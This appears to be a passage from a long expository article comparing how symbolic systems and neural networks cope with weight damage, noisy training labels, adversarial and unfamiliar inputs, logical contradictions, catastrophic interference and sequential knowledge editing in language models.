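If the right token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 3. This refines the sparrow's margin above its threshold by also accounting for how close some of the wrong answers come. Before fine-tuning, models trained with Muon always predicted better than those trained with AdamW, an older optimizer. Muon also gave the higher ratio when there was little training data. With more data, AdamW gave the higher ratio, and its models withstood fine-tuning better. A model's accuracy before a disturbance therefore does not indicate how much slack it has.

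Noise can improve a large model at some tasks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) copied Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight in each copy. They tested the copies on tasks such as mathematics, programming and chemistry. More copies beat the original at a given task when the model was larger. The copies that improved most at one task usually got worse at others. Part of the gain came from putting answers in the required format, so a higher score did not always mean better reasoning.

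These results are compatible with those of Springer and colleagues, who measured how well a model predicts general text. A disturbed copy can lose some of this ability and still do better on one test. Gan and Isola also varied model size, while Springer and colleagues varied how long the model trained.

Temporary noise in activations can also have mild effects. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports a control test in which models read a sentence under such noise and then answered a simple question, such as whether the sentence was in English. For most models, the share of correct "yes" answers fell only slightly, even at the strongest noise tested.

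### The size of a change and the harm it does

It may seem odd that a network can tolerate noise in every weight but not a change in one. Part of the answer is that the single change can be larger. The total size of a disturbance is the straight-line distance between the old weights and the new ones, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For noise of 0.005 in each of 32 billion weights, the distance is

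$$0.005 \times \sqrt{32{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 900.$$

In 16-bit floating point, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.02 changes it by about 1,300. By this measure, that one flip disturbs the network more than noise in all 32 billion weights. The noise also partly cancels in every sum, while the flip's change is all in one weight.

Deleting two super weights ruins OLMo-1B, even though it barely changes the network's weights overall. The largest weights in the model are about 0.83, so the deletion moves the network by at most 1.2, a tiny fraction of the distance that noise moves a large Qwen2.5 model. It does so much harm because it removes something the model uses for every token. The size of a change is therefore not enough to predict its harm, which also depends on whether the change can cancel out and how much the rest of the network relies on the damaged part.

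Graceful degradation therefore survives in modern networks for small, independent errors spread over many weights, which is the kind of damage connectionists had in mind. The two exceptions, exponent-bit errors and the loss of super weights, have different causes. Errors in exponent bits are dangerous because of how computers store numbers, which supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that damage resistance depends on implementation. In some small networks, Hong and colleagues reduced the vulnerable share of weights from 50 percent to 1 or 2 percent by storing them with fewer bits. Super weights support the spare-capacity critics, because ordinary training left some models dependent on a handful of weights. A different number format would not protect Llama-7B from losing its super weight, because a weight set to zero has the same value in every format.

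## How each kind handles noisy data and unexpected inputs

Researchers can give a symbolic system and a neural network the same faulty examples, so the effects of noisy data are easier to compare than the effects of internal damage. Damage is hard to compare because a knowledge base contains nothing equivalent to a network's weights.

Data can be wrong while a system is learning, as when a bat is labeled a bird, or once the system is in use, as when a sparrow is recorded as having no beak. A learner that copes well with false labels can still produce a rule that fails on a single false observation, so the two stages need separate tests.

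### Decision trees and neural networks

In *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991) compared a neural network with ID3, a symbolic program that learns decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by testing one feature at a time. To build one, ID3 finds the feature that best separates the categories, splits the examples by their values for that feature, and repeats this within each group. The network learned by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting the weights in every layer to reduce error.

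The five tasks were diagnosing soybean diseases, judging chess endgames, diagnosing hearing disorders, detecting heart disease, and pronouncing English words from the NETtalk data. With undamaged data, the network averaged 82.2 percent correct on new cases and ID3 averaged 78.5 percent, but the network took about 150 times as long to train. Shavlik and colleagues then damaged the data in three ways:

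| Damage | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Each feature value and each category had the same chance of changing to another | Network better on soybeans and chess, ID3 better on hearing disorders, similar decline on the other two |
| Missing values | Each feature value had the same chance of being deleted | Network did well on all five tasks, ID3 poorly on some |
| Missing features | Whole features disappeared from every example | Similar decline |

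One explanation for the network's small advantage under noise is that it weighs all the features together, while a decision tree tests them one at a time. In the tree, a wrong value for a feature tested near the top can send a case down the wrong branch.

ID3 performed this well partly because it allowed for error. It stopped extending a branch when no remaining feature improved its predictions by a statistically significant amount, and it gave that branch the most common category among its examples. A single mislabelled soybean plant was therefore unlikely to produce a separate branch. Shavlik and colleagues thought newer ways of pruning trees might close the remaining gap.

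The results understate how well both systems learned, because the test cases were as noisy as the training cases. At 20 percent noise, even a system that knew every true category would lose about 20 points, because a fifth of the test cases were mislabeled.

Distributed representations did not always help. In one version of the pronunciation task, the network gave its answer as a pattern over 26 output units instead of one unit per answer. This raised accuracy on clean data from 63 to 72 percent. But when Shavlik and colleagues added 10 percent noise to a smaller training set, accuracy ranged from 27 to 44 percent over three runs that differed only in random starting weights. With 25 percent noise, it ranged from 0.1 to 19 percent. Accuracy varied only a little between runs when the network used one unit per answer.

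### Learning rules from false labels

Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning that finds logical rules from examples. The learner receives background facts, positive examples such as "the sparrow is a bird", and negative examples, which are false statements such as "the bat is a bird". In the standard form, the learner must find rules that imply every positive example and no negative one.

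One false label can make a learner fail or overfit if it must fit every example. If the data label a bat as a bird, the correct rule for birds no longer fits, and the learner must either give up or add a special rule for the bat. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes adding extra rules just to cover noisy examples as a common form of overfitting.

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, replaced the strict requirement with a gradual one. Their system, ∂ILP, works like this:

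1. It generates many candidate rules from a template.
2. It gives each candidate a weight, instead of simply accepting or rejecting it.
3. It applies the weighted rules to the background facts, which produces conclusions with truth values between 0 and 1.
4. It compares these conclusions with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error, as in training a neural network.

A few false labels now only add to the total error. To test this, Evans and Grefenstette moved a share of the positive examples to the negative group and the same share of negative examples to the positive group. The table gives the mean squared error on test data, where 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong:

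| Share mislabelled | Number before another | Less than | Member of a list | Son | Connected points | Undirected link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.117 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 0.425 | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 0.686 | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.302 |
| 90% | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.182 | 0.504 | 0.833 | 0.499 |

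Evans and Grefenstette contrasted this gradual decline with the sharp rise in error that, they wrote, traditional rule learners show after a single false label. But they did not test a traditional learner in the noise experiment, and their comparison with one, Metagol, used error-free data.

*Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) provides the missing comparison. Its symbolic learner, ILASP3, searches for the rules that minimise their total length plus a penalty for each example they get wrong.

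The allowance for wrong examples protects against scattered mistakes better than against consistent ones. Suppose the learner chooses the rules with the lowest score, and each condition, conclusion and wrong example adds one point. The bird rule has three conditions and a conclusion, so it scores 4. If one bat is mislabeled "bird", keeping just this rule and counting the bat as a wrong example gives a score of 5. Adding a second rule of the same length to cover the bat would raise the score to 8, so the learner ignores the false label. But if the data contain five bats, all labeled "bird", ignoring them gives a score of 9, so the learner adopts the false rule.

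Law and colleagues ran ILASP3 on five of the six tasks that Evans and Grefenstette had used. On most of them, ILASP3 and Evans and Grefenstette's system had similar errors when up to 40 percent of the labels were false. The comparison is approximate because the two systems could not consider exactly the same rules, but it shows that a symbolic learner can handle mislabelled data.

The penalty for long rules probably doesn't explain all of ILASP3's tolerance of noise. In this comparison, Law and colleagues set the penalty for getting an example wrong much higher than the penalty for adding a rule. Both systems also limited the kinds of rules they could learn, and a learner that cannot express a rule for a single case cannot memorize a false label for it.

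Above 50 percent noise, the systems behaved differently. When the target was "less than", ILASP3 learned "greater than or equal to", which gave it an error close to 1. Law and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, because most of the labels described the opposite relation. With 90 percent of the labels false, ∂ILP still had an error below 0.2 on list membership, but Law and colleagues suspect that it could not express "not a member". A low error under extreme noise can therefore mean that a system is unable to learn the relation that most of the labels describe.

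A system that allows for errors in its data can also dismiss rare but correct examples as noise. In another test, ILASP3 learned rules from video for when two people start or stop meeting. The data contained 24,530 pairs of successive moments, but the group of people meeting changed at only 22 points. Law and colleagues set a penalty of 100 for getting each of these changes wrong, because they expected that with equal penalties ILASP3 would treat the changes as noise and learn no rules.

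Later symbolic learners also use this approach. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) describes a 2024 method by Hocquette and colleagues as the state of the art for noisy examples. That method looks for the rules that give the shortest combined description of the rules and the data, known as the minimum description length. The 2025 paper's own method uses a related measure and does about as well on noisy data and better with few examples.

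Some papers still express the older view that symbolic learners handle noise poorly. *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples* (2021) says that standard methods fail to find a theory when labels are wrong, and *ANDRE* (2026) calls classical rule learning brittle under uncertainty. *ANDRE* introduces a neurosymbolic learner, which combines neural training with logical rules, and reports that it clearly outperforms earlier neurosymbolic systems under moderate label noise. That comparison does not show an advantage over symbolic learners that allow for error.

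Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, trained a neural network on randomly generated logical formulas so that it could propose rules for new data without retraining. The network chooses conditions partly from statistics, such as how often each feature occurs in positive and negative examples. Suppose 90 percent of birds and 10 percent of other animals have a beak, and the data contain equal numbers of both. If a random 20 percent of the labels are false, the figures become 74 and 26 percent. More generally, when a share $p$ of the labels is false,

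$$\text{observed gap} = (1-2p) \times \text{true gap}.$$

Beaks remain useful evidence as long as fewer than half the labels are false. At one half the gap disappears, and above that it reverses, which is why ILASP3 learned the opposite relation. The calculation is the same whether the finished rule uses exact or gradual matching.

Language models can also infer rules from examples in a prompt. *Patterns Over Principles* (February 2025) tests them on tasks such as base-7 arithmetic and simple ciphers, with some deliberately wrong examples, and describes their reasoning as fragile under this noise. The study predates the latest models, so it is a poor guide to them.

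### Translation systems trained on faulty text

In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) compared a neural translation system with an older, phrase-based one and found that noisy data sometimes harmed the neural system far more. A phrase-based system stores a table of matching phrases in two languages and combines them using scores for accuracy and fluency. Unlike an expert system, it is not purely symbolic, because its discrete entries have probabilities that the program estimates from translated text.

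Khayrallah and Koehn trained both systems to translate German into English, using about 83 million words and punctuation marks in each language. They then retrained them with faulty text added, in amounts from 5 to 100 percent of the original. The scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, and higher is better:

| Added text | Neural, 5% added | Phrase-based, 5% added | Neural, 100% added | Phrase-based, 100% added |
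|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 24.0 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| Sentences with the wrong translations | 26.5 | 24.0 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| German words in random order | 26.9 | 24.0 | 25.5 | 23.7 |
| French instead of English translations | 26.7 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| German sentences copied as their own translations | 17.6 | 23.8 | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Unfiltered web text | 27.4 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

The neural system lost only 1.9 points when half of all the training pairs had the wrong translation, but it lost 9.6 when fewer than one pair in 20 had the German copied in place of a translation. The wrong translations were chosen at random, so their effects on training conflict and partly cancel. The copies all train the system to repeat the German.

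When the German sentences copied into the training data as their own translations amounted to 20 percent of the clean text, 60 percent of the network's translations were exact copies of the German input. The phrase-based system copied at most one sentence. The network's translations improved early in training, then got worse as it overfitted the copied sentences. It was trained with dropout, which evidently didn't prevent this.

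The phrase table probably kept the damage local because it weighs the possible translations of each phrase separately. If 5 percent of the text consists of copies, translating "Haus" as "house" has about 20 times as much support as leaving it as "Haus". In the network, the copied sentences changed weights that it used for all its translations, so it tended to copy other sentences too.

Khayrallah and Koehn checked 200 sentence pairs from the web text by hand. Only 23 percent were acceptable and 41 percent were mismatched, yet adding the web text slightly improved the phrase-based system. The neural system translated better than the phrase-based system in most of the tests because it started 3.2 points ahead. It was a recurrent network, an older design than the Transformer, so losses in current systems may differ in size. The comparison still shows that noise can harm a neural network more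 than a system built from discrete entries.

### Robustness curves

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measured how trained networks respond to increasingly noisy inputs. They used small networks on five data sets and added random noise only during testing. Noise of size 1 is as large as the natural spread of an input feature.

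For each noise level $\sigma$, they found the smallest error $\theta$ for which

$$P(\text{error with noise } \sigma \leq \theta) \geq 0.95.$$

This is a cautious estimate because 95 percent of noisy trials do no worse. A robustness curve plots $\theta$, divided by the network's error without noise, against $\sigma$, so a height of 2 means that noise has doubled the error.

The curves are roughly S-shaped. At first the error grows slowly, then it climbs steeply, and finally it levels off because the network has little predictive ability left to lose. Levene and Harris fitted each curve with the Gompertz function, a standard formula for growth that eventually stops:

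$$f(\sigma) = d + (a-d)\,e^{-e^{-b(\sigma-c)}}.$$

Here $d$ is the lowest level, $a$ is the highest, $b$ sets the steepness, and $c$ is the noise level at which the error grows fastest. The "knee" is the bend where growth changes from slow to fast. The formula fitted all the data sets very closely.

The table shows the results for the three classification tasks when every numeric input was noisy. The error is a Brier score, which compares the network's stated probabilities with the right answer. It is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for completely confident wrong ones. The errors at noise 1 follow from the fitted curves:

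| Task | Error without noise | Noise that doubles the error | Error at noise 1 | Error from equal guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.106 | More than 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The heart disease network started with a much higher error than the others and had less room to get worse, so it isn't necessarily the most robust just because its error never doubled. At noise 1, the breast cancer network's error had grown fivefold but was still only about as high as the heart disease network's error without noise. Levene and Harris also left categorical features, such as sex, unchanged, and these made up 19 of the 28 heart disease inputs.

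Their overall ranking also ignores how high the curves go, because it rescales each one to run from 0 to 1 and compares only how early they rise. The heart disease network ranked fourth of the five, while the network that predicted cancer deaths from the calendar year ranked as the most robust, although noise of just 0.05 doubled its error.

These curves only partly show graceful degradation. Small amounts of noise usually did little harm, but beyond the knee the error grew faster than the noise. The breast cancer curve had no flat stage when most or all of the inputs were noisy. Levene and Harris did not draw such curves for decision trees or sets of rules, but researchers could, because the method uses only a system's inputs and outputs.

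### Small changes chosen to do harm

A network whose accuracy barely drops under random noise can still fail if someone chooses the noise to cause an error. A Viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a network that recognizes stop signs but fails when a small percentage of the pixels change. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

The reason is the same addition that protects networks from random noise. Suppose a network judges a photograph with 10,000 pixels by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. A positive score means "bird", and a photograph of a sparrow scores 1. A change of 0.02 to every pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, is hard to see.

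If the changes are random, they mostly cancel. If an attacker brightens every pixel with a negative weight and darkens every pixel with a positive one, they all push the same way. For $n$ pixels, weights of size $w$ and changes of size $\eta$,

$$\text{typical random effect} = \eta w\sqrt{n} = 0.02, \qquad \text{chosen effect} = \eta w n = 2.$$

The random changes leave the score close to 1, but the chosen changes lower it to −1, so the network no longer classifies the input as a bird. The chosen changes have $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of the random ones, or 100 times here, and the ratio grows with the number of inputs. Adding inputs therefore improves protection against random noise but gives an attacker more places to make tiny changes.

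Real networks have many layers, but they often respond to small changes in an image roughly as if they simply added up its pixels. Testing them with random noise almost never finds the harmful combination of changes, because thousands of independent changes would have to line up by chance.

An attacker can't change the inputs to the three-condition bird rule by 2 percent, because a condition such as "has a beak" is either true or false. But a single false fact is enough to make the rule fail. If a network supplies the facts from photographs, an attacker can cause the network to report a false one, and the rule will then give a wrong answer even though its logic is applied correctly.

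### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

An input can also mislead a network without anyone intending it. Suppose a network has learned to tell crows from sparrows, and someone shows it a black teapot. The network has no third answer. It computes a score for each bird and usually converts the scores into probabilities with this formula:

$$P(\text{crow}) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{crow}}}}{e^{s_{\text{crow}}} + e^{s_{\text{sparrow}}}}.$$

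If the dark colour gives "crow" a score of 6 and "sparrow" a score of 2, the network outputs a 98 percent probability that the teapot is a crow. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the input resembles either bird. If an unusual input doubled both scores, the probability would rise to 99.97 percent. MYCIN's cholera advice was also wrong without any warning, but the network's error comes with a high probability that makes it look trustworthy.

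The Communications of the ACM article suggests that a system should look again or gather more data when its confidence is low. This would help with a blurred sparrow but not with the teapot. The article also suggests checking how well the input matches typical inputs that were given the same label in the past. This is more useful for the teapot, which would match past pictures of crows poorly even though "crow" was the better of the two available answers.

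Systems that reason with explicit probabilities can also become overconfident. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a system that uses unreliable observations to track an agent's progress through a task. The system treats each observation as new evidence, so if the agent stands still and receives the same faulty reading repeatedly, the system becomes increasingly certain even though the repeated readings add no information. The belief network described earlier avoids this problem only if its symptoms are independent.

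Rules can have an advantage when unfamiliar inputs follow a familiar pattern. Evans and Grefenstette connected ∂ILP to a network that recognized handwritten digits and trained the combined system to judge whether the left digit was smaller than the right one. They withheld every picture of certain pairs from training. An ordinary network that had seen 2 with 3 and 3 with 4, but never 2 with 4, had no basis for comparing 2 with 4. Its accuracy fell as they withheld more pairs, while the combined system still did well with 70 percent of the pairs missing.

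The combined system could learn the general rule that one number is less than another if the second comes directly after the first or can be reached from it by a chain of such steps. But Evans and Grefenstette had given this system, and not the ordinary network, the order of the numbers as background facts, so the comparison shows the value of suitable background knowledge as much as the value of rules. The rules also could not correct misread digits. The recognition network read 98 percent of digits correctly, so it read both digits correctly in only about 96 percent of pairs.

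### Exact matching or no allowance for error

There are two competing explanations for why symbolic systems perform worse on noisy data. One is that they rely on exact matching, so a rule doesn't apply at all to an input that almost matches it. The other is that some learning methods require the rules to fit every example.

For false labels, the evidence favours the second explanation. ILASP3's finished rules match exactly, yet it learned from mislabelled data about as well as ∂ILP. *Weight Learning in a Probabilistic Extension of Answer Set Programs* (2018) shows that attaching weights to rules is not enough without an allowance for error. In that system, a single observation that is impossible under the program makes the probability of all the data zero, whatever the weights, so learning cannot proceed. The remedy is to add a "noise atom", an extra fact that marks an observation as a possible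 mistake and gives it a low probability instead of zero.

Exact matching matters more once the system is in use, because even the correct bird rule can fail on one false observation. ID3's results may reflect this problem. ID3 allowed for error during training and could follow several branches when a value was missing, but the network still handled missing values better. However, Shavlik and colleagues damaged the training and test data together, so their results can't separate poor learning from poor matching.

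An experiment could separate them by training four learners on the same animals and the same features:

| | Must fit every training example | May leave some examples wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Every condition must match** | Strict rule learner | Rule learner with penalties |
| **Enough conditions must match** | Strict threshold learner | Threshold learner with penalties |

The researchers would first train all four learners with false labels and test them on correct observations. If the two with penalties did equally well and the two strict ones did equally badly, the strict learners' lack of any allowance for errors would explain their losses. The researchers would then train all four on correct data and test them with false observations. If the threshold learners did better whether or not they had penalties, exact matching would explain the other learners' losses. Both tests must be scored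 against correct answers so that no learner loses points for being right.

The false observations should include consistent errors as well as random ones. If an observer always overlooked beaks, a rule that requires a beak would reject the sparrow, while a threshold learner with enough other cues would still recognize it. But if every bat in the training data were labeled a bird, a penalty or a threshold might not help, because the mistake would look like a real pattern.

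## What one changed fact does to the rest of memory

Once a program stores a false observation, later conclusions can depend on it. So the two sides also disagree about how far a change to one stored item spreads, whether the change is an accident or a correction.

Changing one fact in a symbolic system leaves the other entries unchanged, although conclusions that depend on that fact may become wrong. In a network with distributed representations, changing one fact alters weights that also encode other facts.

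### Proving anything from one false fact

Suppose a knowledge base correctly says that the bat is not a bird, and someone adds the false fact that it is. In classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks, four lines are then enough to prove that Paris is in Peru:

1. The bat is a bird. (The false fact.)
2. The bat is not a bird. (The correct fact.)
3. The bat is a bird or Paris is in Peru. (From line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
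4. Paris is in Peru. (From lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the first part of line 3.)

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* credits this argument to the logician C. I. Lewis. The argument does not depend on Paris, so the same steps prove every other statement and its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) calls a logic explosive if a contradiction proves every statement in it. Carnielli and Marcos write that classical logic "cannot survive contradictions."

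A symbolic system that used all of classical logic would therefore be extremely brittle. If one bit records whether a statement is true, flipping that bit could ruin the whole system. Contradictions are also common in practice. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes them to data-entry mistakes and to combining several sources, and says they cause problems for databases with theorem provers. Many theorem provers test a statement by assuming it is false and searching for a contradiction. If the knowledge base already contains a contradiction, the prover can find that one and report a proof of whatever statement the user asked about.

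### Why working systems seldom explode

Most rule-based programs avoid the problem because they use only a small part of classical logic. To reach line 3, such a program would need a rule that joins any statement to any other with "or", and programmers have no reason to write one. A program with both facts about the bat in its memory still classifies the sparrow correctly. The contradiction affects only rules that use one of those two facts. If one rule sends birds to the aviary and another sends animals that are not birds to the mammal house, both fire, and the program assigns the bat to both places.

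A truth maintenance system goes further and removes the contradiction. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, described a program that records the reasons, called justifications, for each belief. When someone adds or withdraws a fact, the program uses them to update its beliefs without working everything out again. Such a system runs beside the inference engine, the part that applies the rules. Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* notes that it can also explain answers to users.

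Suppose a zoo's knowledge base contains six statements about a new arrival called Pip, and a keeper then reports that Pip cannot fly:

| | Statement | Justification | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pip has feathers, has a beak and lays eggs | A keeper's observation | Stays |
| 2 | Pip is a typical bird | Assumption | Goes |
| 3 | Pip is a bird | Statement 1 and the bird rule | Stays |
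| 4 | Pip can fly | Statements 2 and 3 | Goes |
| 5 | Pip needs a roofed enclosure | Statement 4 | Goes |
| 6 | Pip needs a vet who treats birds | Statement 3 | Stays |

The report contradicts statement 4. The system traces statement 4 back to statements 2 and 3, and statement 3 back to statement 1. So the mistake must be in the first keeper's observation, the assumption that Pip is typical, the bird rule, the rule about flying or the new report. If the designers have told the system to give up assumptions first, it withdraws statement 2. Statement 4 then has no justification, so the system withdraws it and statement 5 as well. Statements 3 and 6 stay because they don't depend on the assumption.

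Doyle also used the justifications to speed up searches. When a line of reasoning fails, dependency-directed backtracking goes straight to an assumption behind the failure instead of undoing the most recent steps one by one.

The justifications identify which beliefs could be mistaken, but not which of them is. If Pip can in fact fly and the second keeper was watching a different bird, the system drops a true assumption and keeps a false report. Its beliefs no longer contradict each other, but some are wrong.

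Another approach leaves the contradiction in place and changes the logic. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version, preservationism, which the logicians Schotch and Jennings developed around 1978. It divides the statements into as few internally consistent groups as possible and allows inferences only from statements in the same group. The two facts about the bat go into different groups. Line 3 of the proof still follows from line 1, but line 4 depends on both facts, so the proof stops there.

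A database can use a similar method to answer queries. It checks every way of restoring consistency by removing as few facts as possible, and returns only the answers that hold in all of them. In the bat example there are two ways, since removing either fact is enough. The sparrow is a bird in both cases, so the database returns that answer, but it gives no definite answer about the bat.

Many paraconsistent logics lose some sound conclusions along with the absurd ones, because they block the proof by giving up the step that leads to line 4. That step infers B from "A or B" and "not A". A diagnostic program needs it to conclude that a patient has one of two diseases after ruling out the other.

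### New learning that erases old learning

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen showed that training a neural network on something new can almost completely disrupt what it learned before. They called this catastrophic interference. Connectionists already knew that new training disturbs earlier learning, but some had described the effect as mild.

*The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* (Murre, 1992) describes a network trained on simple addition. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, and it represented each digit by three neighbouring active units in a row of 12. The digit 1 was 011100000000 and the digit 2 was 001110000000, so 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 shared five of their six active digit units.

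The network first practised the 17 sums that include a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. It then practised only the sums that include a 2. Murre reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100 percent to 57 percent after one run through the second set, and to 30 percent after two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy fell to 20 percent within five runs and to 1 percent after five more. By 15 runs, the network could not answer any of the original sums.

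The network easily learned all the sums when it was trained on both sets together, so it had enough capacity for them. Training on one set after the other caused the harm.

McCloskey and Cohen also compared a network with people in a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood. The volunteers learned pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually, whereas a network given a similar task forgot its first list catastrophically. This was awkward for connectionists, who had cited gradual loss after damage as evidence that networks resemble the mind.

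French attributes the problem to the same shared weights that let networks generalize and degrade gracefully. The 100-cue bird network shows why. Each weight is 1 and the threshold is 50. Suppose the network meets a kiwi, which shows only 40 cues. To raise the kiwi's score to 50, training adds 0.25 to each of those 40 weights. A platypus has 45 cues, so the network used to classify it correctly as not a bird. But if it has 35 cues in common with the kiwi, its score also rises:

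$$\text{rise} = \text{correction} \times \frac{\text{cues in common}}{\text{cues of the new animal}} = 10 \times \frac{35}{40} = 8.75.$$

The platypus now scores 53.75 and counts as a bird, although nobody trained the network on platypuses. Adding "if it is a kiwi, it is a bird" to a rule base would not have affected platypuses.

Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 in the same 40 weights would typically have moved the platypus's score by only about 1.5, because the errors partly cancel. Training has a larger effect because it pushes all 40 weights the same way. A network can therefore withstand random damage but lose old knowledge to new learning, even when the learning changes its weights no more than the damage does.

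Extra units can protect a network from faults, but they don't solve the problem of overwriting. Murre trained small networks on ten random patterns, one after another, and afterwards the networks reproduced the patterns worse than they had before any training. Increasing the hidden layer from 5 to 20 units made little difference and may have done slight harm. Murre's explanation is that about half the hidden units are active for any pattern, so two patterns share more active units in a larger layer.

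Practising old items does help. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the addition experiment in 1989 and found that the network relearned the ones sums faster than it learned a new set, so some of the old knowledge had survived. They then trained a network in overlapping stages, so that it kept practising older sums for a while as it learned new ones. After a final stage without any practice on the ones sums, it still got more than 12 of the 13 right on average. Murre had similar success by mixing a few randomly chosen old patterns with each new one.

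Another remedy is to use fewer active units for each item, which reduces the overlap and helps protect against overwriting. French warns that such networks generalize less well and are worse at telling items apart.

*Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes a technique of Hetherington's that gave a more promising result. He first trained the network on a large body of items similar to those it would learn later. According to French, this eliminated interference in subjects with a lot of internal structure, because new items then resembled ones the network already knew. Language models have far more prior training of this kind, so one might expect them to accept new facts easily.

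### How many edits a language model tolerates

Knowledge editing changes a language model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT locate weights that seem to hold the fact and then calculate how to change them. AlphaEdit adds constraints intended to protect unrelated knowledge. LoRA, a general training method that learns a small adjustment to the original weights, can also be used to edit facts.

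A single edit can sometimes make a model collapse. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), using ROME to make a model answer that China is in Antarctica raised the model's perplexity 50-fold. Earlier research had linked such collapses to subjects that are a single token at the start of the prompt, as "China" was here. The change to the weights was about a thousand times larger than normal, so checking its size could have caught the failure.

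Most edits do much less harm individually, but the harm accumulates. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested up to 100 medical edits in sequence. LoRA's accuracy fell to nearly zero after 50 to 100 edits and MEMIT's declined rapidly, while AlphaEdit still did moderately well after 100.

AlphaEdit's advantage did not last in a longer test. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with each of several methods. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. Those three included AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B and MEMIT on a Mistral model, although MEMIT on Qwen lost only about two percentage points. Anand estimated some of the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit need from a fifth of the usual sample, which may have worsened their results.

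Even the ruined models gave the new answer to every edited question, so testing only the edits would have missed the damage.

The order of learning matters here, as it did in 1989. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that editing still works after 10,000 edits if they are all calculated together, but gives far worse results if the same number are made in sequence. A batch method can look for one change to the weights that suits all the facts. But new facts arrive over time, so many users need sequential editing.

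Researchers disagree about why repeated edits are so harmful. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) attributes the harm to changes along the directions in which a model's internal signals vary least. Suppose a signal's typical size is 10 along one direction and 0.001 along another. An edit that adds 0.01 to both increases the first by a tenth of a percent but makes the second about eleven times its normal size. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the harm to damage along the strongest directions in the weight tables, which it links to the model's general abilities.

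Zhang and colleagues have the more direct evidence, because they tested a remedy. In tests with up to 20,000 edits, protecting the strongest directions preserved much more of the models' general ability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a direction can be fragile without being important to what the model does. Both accounts could be partly right, since one concerns the weights and the other concerns the signals the weights produce.

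### What else an edit changes

Anand also looked for harm that the usual tests miss. A language model often answers using documents from a search, and when a document contradicts the model's memory, the model has to favour one or the other. Anand compared how strongly the model favoured the answer from memory or the document's answer on 174 facts about subjects that none of the edits mentioned. To measure harm, Anand took the error rate on the cases where the model's confidence passed a cut-off, then averaged it over every possible cut-off.

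| 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.5 points |
| LoRA with cautious settings | 62.75% | 29.0 | 10.7 points |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 10.2 points |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.7 | 16.4 points |

The cautious LoRA edits left the MMLU score unchanged but made the model's confidence a much poorer guide to whether it was right. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Even noise strong enough to cut the MMLU score to 37.25 percent raised the average error by only 8.8 points, a smaller increase than MEMIT caused. As in the platypus example, a coordinated change did far more harm than a random one.

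MEMIT's results support this explanation. MEMIT changes five layers, and applying its change to any one layer alone had almost no effect on how much the model relied on documents rather than memory. The harm appeared only when the changes were combined.

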